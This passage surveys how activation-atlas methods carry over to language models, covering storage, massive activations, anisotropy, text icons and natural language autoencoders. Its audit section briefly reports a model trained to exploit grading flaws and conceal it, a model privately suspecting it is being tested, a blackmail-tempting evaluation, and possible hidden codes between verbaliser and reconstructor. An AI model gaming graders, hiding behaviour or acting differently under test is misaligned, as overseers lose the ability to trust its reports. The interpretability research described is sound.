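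Alammar had DistilGPT2 continue the sequence "1, 2, 3". With two components, one was active when the model produced numbers and the other when it produced commas. The number component included 5,449 neurons and the comma component 8,542. The two components shared 4,365 neurons, or four-fifths of the number component, so they are overlapping patterns of activity rather than separate groups of "number neurons" and "comma neurons".

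With five components, the number component split into three, one each for the start, middle and end of the sequence. Another component responded only to the first token. It appeared repeatedly in GPT-2 models regardless of the text, which suggests that it reflects position rather than meaning.

A passage from Dostoyevsky's *Notes from Underground* gave richer results. This time Alammar factorised only the first layer, into ten components. Several matched grammatical categories: pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "would", linking verbs such as "are", and nouns with their adjectives. One responded to commas. Others covered particular stretches of the passage, and Alammar was unsure whether those neurons responded to position directly or to something attention had passed on. When he raised the number of components to eighteen, adverbs and word fragments got their own components. With still more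 components, some responded to individual words, such as "nothing" and "man".

These components are easy to read, so the factorisation itself carries over to text. But the evidence for what they mean is weak. Alammar named them by looking at the tokens that activated them, and he didn't test whether removing a component stopped the model from producing commas. Patterns for pronouns and punctuation are also unsurprising in the first layer, because it has had little chance to combine information from different words.

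The components also describe only the text in that run, just as the factorisation of one photograph describes only that photograph. By the standard used for image classifiers, Ecco's usual output is therefore a local summary. The code accepts several passages at once and puts all their tokens in the same matrix, so a user could fit shared components to a larger sample, although the display still shows one passage at a time.

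Alammar (2021), in *Ecco*, recommends treating such pictures as a starting point for testable hypotheses. His own case study instead used probing classifiers, which are small classifiers trained to recover a chosen property from activation vectors. He describes them as the most common way to link parts of a language model to linguistic properties. He trained probes on BERT using 10,000 tokens with known parts of speech, and compared them with probes trained on random labels to check that they weren't merely memorising words. In one layer, a probe recovered the part of speech with 84.7% accuracy from the MLP neurons, compared with 94.7% from the whole block's output vectors.

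The library offered both methods, and its creator chose probing, which gives a score. A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance, while a set of components has to be interpreted before it can be tested. Linguists had already labelled large amounts of text with parts of speech and other properties, so researchers had plenty to probe for. This may have reduced the demand for maps, although labelled text doesn't help researchers find properties that nobody has thought to label.

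### How much storage does a map need?

Language models have longer activation vectors than InceptionV1, and more layers. At two bytes per number, a common format, one million vectors of 512 numbers take

1,000,000 × 512 × 2 bytes ≈ 1 GB.

A million vectors from one layer of LLaMA-7B, each with 4,096 numbers, take about 8 GB, which an ordinary laptop can store. Carter and colleagues often found 100,000 vectors sufficient for images. If the same were true of text, one layer would need less than 1 GB.

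The amount grows quickly when a researcher wants every layer. Ning and colleagues' sample of 64 passages contains 131,072 tokens, and they recorded vectors at 192 points in the model. In two-byte numbers that comes to

131,072 × 192 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 206 GB.

A million tokens recorded at all 192 points would take about 1.6 TB. That is inconvenient, but an atlas shows a single layer, so a researcher can record one layer, make the map, delete the vectors and run the model again for the next.

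Running the model also takes little compute. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens. A data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in a little over two minutes. The atlas used only one patch per photograph, and taking the same precaution with text means keeping only one token per passage. This requires more compute because the model has to process a whole passage for each token kept. With passages of 100 tokens, the run would take about four hours.

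NMF over all the MLP neurons is more demanding, because the vectors are longer. Even for a small model like DistilGPT2, storing 18,432 activations for each of a million tokens takes 37 GB, or 6 GB for a single layer. A large model would need much more, so a researcher would have to use a version of NMF that processes the data in batches.

Mapping one layer therefore takes little compute, though mapping every layer together takes a lot. Limited compute is still a poor explanation for the rarity of maps, because researchers turned to sparse dictionary learning, which takes more compute than running UMAP on a layer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it requires training a separate network for every layer of interest, and that this network typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

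### When the atlas appeared

Timing may have mattered more. The atlas came out in March 2019, when transformers were beginning to take over language processing. In their 2020 survey, *Visualizing Transformers for NLP*, Braşoveanu and Andonie wrote that transformers had changed the field over the previous three years, and that researchers did not necessarily understand how the networks achieved their results. Researchers needed new methods, and activation atlases were available.

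But by March 2020, a year after the atlas, the people who knew the method best were already working on circuits, groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable computation. *Zoom In* (2020), which Shan Carter co-wrote, opened a series of articles about circuits that month. It proposed studying the connections between neurons, which an atlas doesn't show, to find "meaningful algorithms in the weights". OpenAI illustrated the purpose of Microscope with a claim from the same programme, that one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector.

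This change of interest happened while the group was still studying image networks, so language models can't have caused it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the circuits approach to transformers in 2021, and SAEs followed two years later as a way to find better units than neurons. Sharkey and colleagues place feature visualization among the early global methods and list circuits and sparse dictionary learning among the more recent ones.

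The sequence helps explain why the atlas's creators did not adapt it to language models themselves, but it is less convincing as an explanation for other researchers. Vision researchers developed concept factorisation, including CRAFT in 2022, long after the circuits work began. Language researchers had the layout algorithms, the models and, from 2022, an easy way to extract the vectors.

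## What does the image recipe show when it is run on a language model?

Ning and colleagues ran roughly the first half of the atlas recipe on GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They used old books as input and arranged the vectors with PCA and UMAP, but made no icons and computed no attributions. They ran GPT-2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the longest input it accepts. For LLaMA, they began each passage with the special token that marks the start of a text, and used PCA to cut the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before plotting them.

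It isn't clear which GPT-2 Ning and colleagues used. They name GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 blocks, but they number the blocks from 0 to 11. Twelve blocks would fit the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters according to NVIDIA's *GPT-2* page. MosaicML, a company that trains language models, also pairs 12 layers with a GPT-2 of about that size. The size matters because Ning and colleagues treat blocks 2 to 8 as the middle of the model, and in GPT-2 Large those blocks would all be in the first quarter.

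### Which token, which layer, which average?

An atlas treats all patches alike, but a token's position limits what its vector can represent. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the third token has two earlier tokens to draw on and the thousandth has 999.

It also matters which words are sampled. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, and found that the vectors of words like "the" and "of" vary with context more than those of almost any other word. These words make up much of any text, so a random sample of tokens contains many vectors that are hard to predict from the word alone.

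One alternative is to use a single vector per sentence, though this hides how the model handles each token. In *Exploring Dimensionality Reduction Techniques in Multilingual Transformers*, Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues (2022) took sentence vectors from five models and checked how well the similarity between two vectors matched a reference score for the two sentences. Independent component analysis matched the full vectors' performance with 92% fewer dimensions on average, while UMAP kept only about 40 to 70% of that performance.

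Choosing a layer is also harder than it was for InceptionV1. Ning and colleagues record activations at six points in each block. Three are the rescaled copy of the residual stream that the attention layer takes as input, that layer's output, and the stream after the output is added to it. The other three are the same points for the MLP layer. The stream has the same dimensions throughout the model, so a researcher can plot all the layers together, which is impossible in InceptionV1, where each layer has its own neurons. The drawback is that the plot's two dimensions must then show differences between layers as well as differences between texts.

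Finally, the researcher has to decide what to average. Averaging over passages gives one point per layer and position, and mostly removes differences in what the passages are about. Averaging over positions gives one point per layer and passage, and removes differences between positions instead. Ning and colleagues fitted PCA to all the vectors but usually plotted only averages, because plots of every vector were too cluttered to read.

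### Long vectors take over the map

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the middle layers of both models, the vector for the first token of a passage is far longer than the vectors for the tokens after it.

This is a problem for PCA. Ning and colleagues used an uncentred version, which skips the usual step of subtracting the mean and looks for the direction with the greatest total squared length. Suppose that 1,000 vectors have length 10 and one has length 1,000. Their squared lengths add up to

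1,000 × 10² + 1 × 1,000² = 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,100,000.

The single long vector accounts for 91% of the total, so the first component points in almost the same direction. On a plot scaled to fit that vector, the other thousand appear as a small cluster near the origin. Subtracting the mean first barely helps, because one vector in 1,001 has little effect on the mean.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the combined squared length of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine of the angle between the others and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. The strongest direction then holds at least

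M + αR

of the total M + R. If α is 0.1 in the example, that is 1,010,000 out of 1,100,000, or 92%. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the predicted and measured values nearly coincided. In LLaMA3 8B, the team removed the MLP output that makes the first token's vector so long. They measured how evenly the squared length was spread over different directions, using an entropy that is zero when one direction holds everything. It stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

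Ning and colleagues found that average vector length also rises gradually through the layers and jumps in the last block, even when the first token is excluded. A PCA plot of all layers together therefore mostly reflects the length of the vectors in late layers.

### Where the long vectors come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced the extreme lengths to a few enormous entries. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median entry is 0.2. These enormous entries always occur in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

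These numbers hardly vary with the text. When the team set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When the team instead replaced the four with their average values, accuracy did not change. The model evidently needs these numbers as constants, but they contain almost no information about the text.

The tokens that have massive activations vary by model. In GPT-2, only the first token has them, so leaving it out of the map removes the problem. In LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of", so leaving out only the first token is not enough. Sun and colleagues also found them in some image transformers, on varying patches, so text cannot be the only cause.

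Ning and colleagues produced long vectors far from the start of a passage by giving LLaMA the letter "e" over and over. The vectors stayed fairly short for about 100 tokens, then grew until they were nearly as long as the first token's vector and pointed in a similar direction.

Massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that one or two early layers add the huge values to the stream and a few late layers cancel them by adding their opposites. They could suppress massive activations by changing how the model rescales its vectors, without making it worse at language modelling, which suggests that these values are a by-product of a common design.

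Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry in the input to one MLP layer triggers massive activations in each of six models from four families. When they fed that layer random vectors in LLaMA-3.2-1B, the output had massive activations if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in the other entries they tried. Within each model, massive activations appear in fixed dimensions, so a mapmaker can look for extreme values there instead of guessing which tokens to leave out.

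### Vectors crowded into a narrow cone

Even vectors of equal length can be hard to map if they all point in similar directions. Ethayarajh measured the cosine of the angle between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would average 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, which means the vectors occupy a narrow cone.

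An average cosine of 0.6 also means that, once every vector is scaled to length 1, the first uncentred component of a large sample accounts for at least 60% of the total squared length. That component mostly represents what the vectors have in common, so it is little help in telling them apart.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that the crowding comes from very few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. In two layers of XLNet, a transformer from 2019, a single dimension supplied over 99% of the average similarity. They then deleted the dominant dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. When they deleted three of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variation in the old ones. When they deleted one dimension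 in BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained 5%.

These few dimensions can largely determine which tokens sit side by side in a UMAP layout. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions are strongly correlated with position and punctuation. They also set each dimension to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, so a map based on raw cosines can largely reflect dimensions that have much less effect on what the model predicts.

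PCA has a similar problem. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that in plots of word vectors from BERT and XLNet, the top two components largely reflected how common each word is. GPT-2's vectors mostly shared one direction.

Representations are crowded in newer models too. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average cosine similarities between unrelated pieces of code that never fall below 0.74 in CodeLlama or 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder. The crowding may not be a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that the structure of language favours it, and cites work suggesting that it is inherent to attention. Anyone who wants to see differences between texts still has to correct for it.

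### What the corrections discard

Ning and colleagues used the first three of these corrections:

| Correction | What it fixes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first token | The longest vectors, in models like GPT-2 | One nearly constant vector per passage |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | Long first tokens and long late layers | All information in the lengths |
| Use cosine distance in UMAP | The same | The same |
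| Subtract the mean and the top components | The shared direction | Whatever those directions represent, such as word frequency |
| Standardise each dimension | A few dominant dimensions | Real differences in spread between dimensions |

Discarding a vector's length matters less than one might expect, because GPT-2 and LLaMA rescale each vector before passing it to a layer. Length still has an effect, because adding the same layer output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

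Scaling vectors to length 1 doesn't reduce the influence of the dominant dimensions, because it divides every entry of a vector by the same number. Standardising reduces it by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After Timkey and van Schijndel did this, cosines agreed better with people's judgements of which words are similar. Subtracting the mean is a milder step that dates back to Mu and Viswanath's 2018 work on word embeddings, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) still uses it to compare the embeddings of six recent models. Ning and colleagues neither standardised nor subtracted the mean, so crowding may still have shaped their maps.

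### What the maps then show

With the corrections in place, three patterns appear. The layers line up in order from first to last. The outputs of attention layers and MLP layers occupy different regions, and Ning and colleagues believe nobody had documented this separation before. In GPT-2, successive positions in a passage form a helix, as Scherlis and Yedidia had already found.

LLaMA's positions form a different shape, with a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud of later ones. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, whereas LLaMA handles position only inside attention, by rotating some of the vectors that attention compares. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tail comes from these rotations or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the preceding text gets longer.

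These patterns mostly reflect the model's architecture and the positions of tokens. An activation atlas has regions for fruit, lettering and animal heads, but nothing in these maps corresponds to cookery, travel or any other subject in the books. Two of the patterns are largely predictable from the model's design. Neighbouring layers should have similar vectors because the residual stream is a running sum, and GPT-2 includes position vectors in that sum from the start. The gap between attention and MLP outputs is harder to predict, but it also concerns the model's parts rather than what the model represents about the text.

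The method partly explains this. Most of the PCA plots average over passages, which removes most of the information about topic, and Ning and colleagues coloured their points by layer and position, never by topic. The vectors may still contain information about topic, and a map of one layer, with position averaged out, might show it.

For the UMAP plots, Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen attention and MLP outputs from the middle blocks, then plotted another 500,000 on the same map. They did not average the vectors. Because UMAP is partly random and a peer reviewer raised concerns about its stability, they repeated the runs. GPT-2's maps were similar each time, but LLaMA's sometimes had a few distant outliers that squeezed nearly everything else into a small clump.

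Vector length couldn't be the cause, because they had used cosine distance, which ignores it. They examined 15 of the 64 passages by hand and found outliers in two. One passage had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors, the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe book. The other had 137, nearly all on vertical bars. The cosine similarity between the vectors for the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, yet UMAP put them in almost the same place.

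Fitting on more data made the results worse. With 500,000 vectors, extreme outliers nearly always appeared, and a full day of adjusting the settings did not remove them. Attention and MLP outputs remained separate in every run, even when the outliers squashed them into a corner.

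## How can a point on a text map be shown to a reader?

Even when the layout is stable, readers need to know what each region of the map is about. An activation atlas shows this with icons. The equivalent for text would be a short passage that produces a given vector, but such passages have proved hard to construct.

### Why text has no icons

Feature inversion adjusts an image in tiny steps. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) explains why this doesn't carry over to text. A green pixel can turn red gradually, but there is no word halfway between "green" and "red". A program that edits text has to jump from one token to another, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a jump because it describes the effect of very small changes. Trying every sequence is also infeasible, since BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 2.6 × 10²² sequences of just five tokens.

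Embeddings are continuous, so a program can adjust them by gradient steps, but the resulting list of numbers may not match any token's embedding. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this on a small model in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, and the cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word averaged only 0.24.

Averaging makes a point on a text map even harder to show. A complaint about a late train and a complaint about cold soup might fall in the same cell, but there may be no text whose vector is close to the average of theirs. An image can at least blend two textures or show two objects side by side.

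Text is also slow to read. If a map has 1,000 cells with a ten-word label on each, the 10,000 words take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People can scan 1,000 icons in a few minutes, and can see how one region gradually changes into the next without remembering any labels.

### Attempts to construct a text

Researchers have mostly looked for a text that activates one neuron or direction as strongly as possible. That is a simpler goal than reproducing a whole vector, but the search problem is the same.

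Poerner and colleagues let each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so gradient steps can adjust them. To end up with real words, the program gradually lowers a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 become about 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1. The program also adds random noise so that it tries different words. This technique is called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

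They tested it on Imaginet, a small network trained on image captions. The resulting five-word texts activated the target neurons more strongly than the best passages from a large set of captions, whereas simpler versions of the method did worse than those passages. For one neuron, the best caption fragment, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", produced an activation of 48, while the optimised text, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", produced 64. (The misspelling comes from the model's dictionary.) The method sometimes revealed more than the captions did. A neuron that helped predict the word "race" seemed from the captions to concern horses, but its optimised text also included motorcycles.

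The trick was much less reliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, and often ended with a lower activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the program gave it a low weight early on and could not return to it. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so no gradient led toward it.

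Bäuerle and Wexler had more success with inversion. They ran a sentence through BERT and saved a layer's activations. Then they started from a random sentence of the same length and searched for one that would produce the same activations. In early layers they recovered most of the words. In later layers the search sometimes replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues", which suggests that those layers represent meaning more than exact wording. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to making an icon, but its target was the activations for a whole sentence, which contain much more information than the single vector at a point on a map. Bäuerle and Wexler also describe their results as neither fully reproducible nor predictable.

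In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised an input for each of 924 BERT neurons without requiring it to be a real word, then looked for the nearest word. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. The average cosine similarity between an optimised input and its nearest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

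Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words describe single neurons poorly. They also acknowledge that the search, like an unconstrained search for images, may have found inputs unlike anything BERT normally receives.

Groups of neurons gave better results. For each of 100 words, the team picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised one input for the whole group. The word nearest to the optimised input was never the original with groups of 10 neurons, but it was the original in 67% of cases with groups of 250. The team admits that the test is somewhat circular, because the word determined which neurons went into the group. The result is still encouraging for maps, since a point on a map is a pattern over many neurons. But the inputs were single words, so the experiment provides little evidence about vectors that depend on context.

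### Fluent prompts

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, worked with real tokens throughout and made readability part of the goal. For a prompt t, their program maximises

f(t) − λ C(t),

where f is the activation of the chosen neuron or direction and C measures how surprising the prompt is, per token, to a language model. A large λ favours ordinary prose and a small one favours strong activation. Since no single value suits every neuron, the program keeps eight prompts, each the best so far for a different λ. It works in rounds:

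1. Use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in each prompt.
2. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on every variant and measure f and C.
4. Keep the best variant for each λ.

The method uses the gradient only to make the shortlist, so the gradient's errors do less harm. The team ran 300 rounds on Pythia-12B, an open model, with prompts of 12 tokens. They searched for a prompt that would make "dog" the most likely next word without containing "dog", and one of the more fluent results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your". In another search, the team found that a neuron for phrases like "for example" also responds to the typo "exmaple", which a search of existing text could easily miss.

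Another test is more relevant to maps because it used arbitrary directions in the residual stream. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the prompts they constructed with the best-matching passages from 100 million tokens of ordinary text. When the prompts could be gibberish, they matched the directions better than the passages did, but they did slightly worse when they had to be reasonably fluent. So constructing readable text may have little advantage over finding it.

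Each search took about 200 seconds on one GPU. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reports about 80 seconds per search for each method it compares. Its new method builds several prompts from likely next words, then improves them in separate groups so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. It beat the earlier methods on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. At 80 seconds per search, 1,000 cells would take about 22 hours, so the compute is manageable. The difficulty is that the best-matching texts are often unreadable.

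### Showing text that already exists

The usual alternative, which Cardoso and colleagues call the standard approach, is to run the model on a large collection of text and show the passages that most strongly activate a neuron or feature. A single run can find passages for thousands of features, while prompt searches must be done separately for each one. For a map cell, a researcher could show the passages whose vectors are closest to the cell's average, much as Colin and colleagues used photographs instead of icons.

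Real passages are easy to read but can mislead. If a feature responds to legal language and all the legal texts in the collection are in French, a reader can't tell from the passages whether the feature responds to legal language or to French. As Baeumel and colleagues recount, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a BERT neuron could appear to encode a clear concept in one dataset and an unrelated one in another. Passages also take longer to read than labels. Five 30-word passages for each of 1,000 cells add up to 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading.

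Researchers therefore often ask another language model to read the top passages and write a label. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one SAE feature in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "names starting with 'Ber'", while GPT-4o mini described references to the name "Ber" or similar variations. Only the first label clearly implies that "Bertrand" will activate the feature. A label also reflects any bias in the passages and any mistakes by the labelling model.

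The logit lens can label a point without using passages. It converts a vector from a middle layer directly into token scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer, and the top few tokens can serve as a label. This is fast, but each entry is a single token, often only part of a word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to phrases by computing a direction for each candidate phrase and ranking the candidates by how well their directions match the vector. With either method, the reader has to guess what connects the listed words or phrases.

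### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that writes whole paragraphs about a vector (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and writes an explanation in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the explanation alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the explanation must have contained the information needed to recover the vector.

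Both start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation vector, suitably rescaled. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the vector. It reads the explanation, and a final learned step converts its own vector for the last token into a guess at the original. If h is the original vector, scaled to length 1, and z is the explanation, the two models are trained to reduce

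L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The team reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus L divided by the error from always guessing the mean vector. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75.

Training has two stages. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation vector in place of an embedding. To give both models a warm start, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 read several hundred thousand text snippets and describe what a model might be attending to at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

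The second stage is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. For each vector, the verbaliser writes several explanations, the reconstructor scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor also learns from the same explanations, by ordinary gradient steps. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

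The verbaliser learns from scores alone, so gradients never have to pass through the words, which was the obstacle that stopped the earlier methods. The compute-heavy search happens once, during training, and afterwards the verbaliser can explain any vector from its layer in a single pass. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs.

The two models could develop a private code, in which the explanation reads like English but carries its information in features such as the order of its sentences. To check for this, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the meaning. In early runs without a warm start, however, the explanations sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

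### What the explanations found in audits

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Well before the answer began, explanations of its vectors repeatedly described the user as really being a Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

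In another case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The team edited the explanation to replace the rabbit with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's residual stream. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked cleanly only about half the time. Labels made from top passages rarely get this kind of causal check.

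The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They explained 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The measure is crude, and in a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it caught less suspicion than the model expressed openly, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant sentences.

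The most demanding test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. AI agents given the explanations could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while agents given an SAE could not do so reliably. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the grading flaws, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

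### Is this the missing icon?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) serves much of the same purpose as an icon. It turns a vector into readable text, and its reconstructor gives a score for how well the text matches the vector, as the cosine does for an icon. In principle, an NLA could explain the average vector of every cell in a text atlas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method only reads out individual vectors and gives no insight into the geometry of representations. A layout shows that geometry, though imperfectly, so an NLA and a layout would complement each other.

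An icon is an input that makes the network produce roughly the target vector, whereas an NLA explanation is a description that only the specially trained reconstructor can turn back into the vector. The verbaliser was also trained on the vectors of individual tokens, so its descriptions of averages may be less reliable.

The explanations are also long, at about 500 tokens each, or perhaps 375 words, so reading one for each cell of a 1,000-cell map would take 25 hours. Another model could shorten them, but the FVE dropped substantially when the team condensed them to two or three sentences, and a ten-word label would lower it even more.

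### Does the text describe the vector?

More seriously, the explanations may not be true. A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might write a convincing paragraph from what it learned in training while using little information from the vector.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a vector into the prompt of an ordinary model, and Latent Interpretation Tuning trains a model to answer questions about activations. A common benchmark includes questions such as which currency is used in a country that the target model has just read about. Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser only the text, without any vectors.

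| Model | Text only | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

A verbaliser can therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model, but not the verbaliser, made-up facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Neither method recovered any of the facts. When only the verbaliser knew the facts, it attributed them to the target model in 12% to 50% of cases.

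These experiments did not test NLAs, which are trained on a different objective. But the same worry applies to the audit of the deceptive model, because the verbaliser started as a copy of that model and so may already have contained information about the grading flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training drawing out this latent information. That may be just as useful to an auditor, but it is a defect in a map, where a label should come from the vector it is attached to. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on most of their tests, which they use only to compare NLAs with each other.

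Two later experiments used models that the verbaliser had not been trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, but a verbaliser might do this by guessing from the hints, such as "ship" from sails and harbours. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's, which should cancel much of what both models take from the text. The explanations of these differences still revealed the secret word for most of the models, which is better evidence that the vectors themselves contribute to the explanations.

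### Good scores with false explanations

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start by retraining an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When every description in the warm start ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning took within 100 steps to remove the sentence, which takes up space without helping to identify the vector.

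They then asked Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. Another Claude model later judged what share of the claims in the explanations was true of the text.

| Warm start | Final FVE | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The reconstructor did nearly as well with almost entirely false explanations as with ordinary ones. This may be partly because even the false explanations usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA whose warm start covered only the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so the other paragraphs may add little. The false claims could also be consistently wrong. If the verbaliser always outputs "Portuguese fishing villages" for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn the association.

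Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies a vector, and that a text can do this while describing the vector wrongly. Someone at a party can pick out a stranger as "the man with the martini" even if his glass contains water. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in an explanation separately, instead of treating good reconstruction as proof that the whole explanation is faithful.

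Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separately measured how useful and how true the explanations were from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanation correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about features of the original text such as topic, tense and sentiment. It picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 97% of the time. But the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations. For a sentence giving the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, one explanation got the subject right but offered three different invented names.

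When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their own NLAs. Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true statement. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise, as "horizontal" does. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller rise in false claims, though it can still reward false wording.

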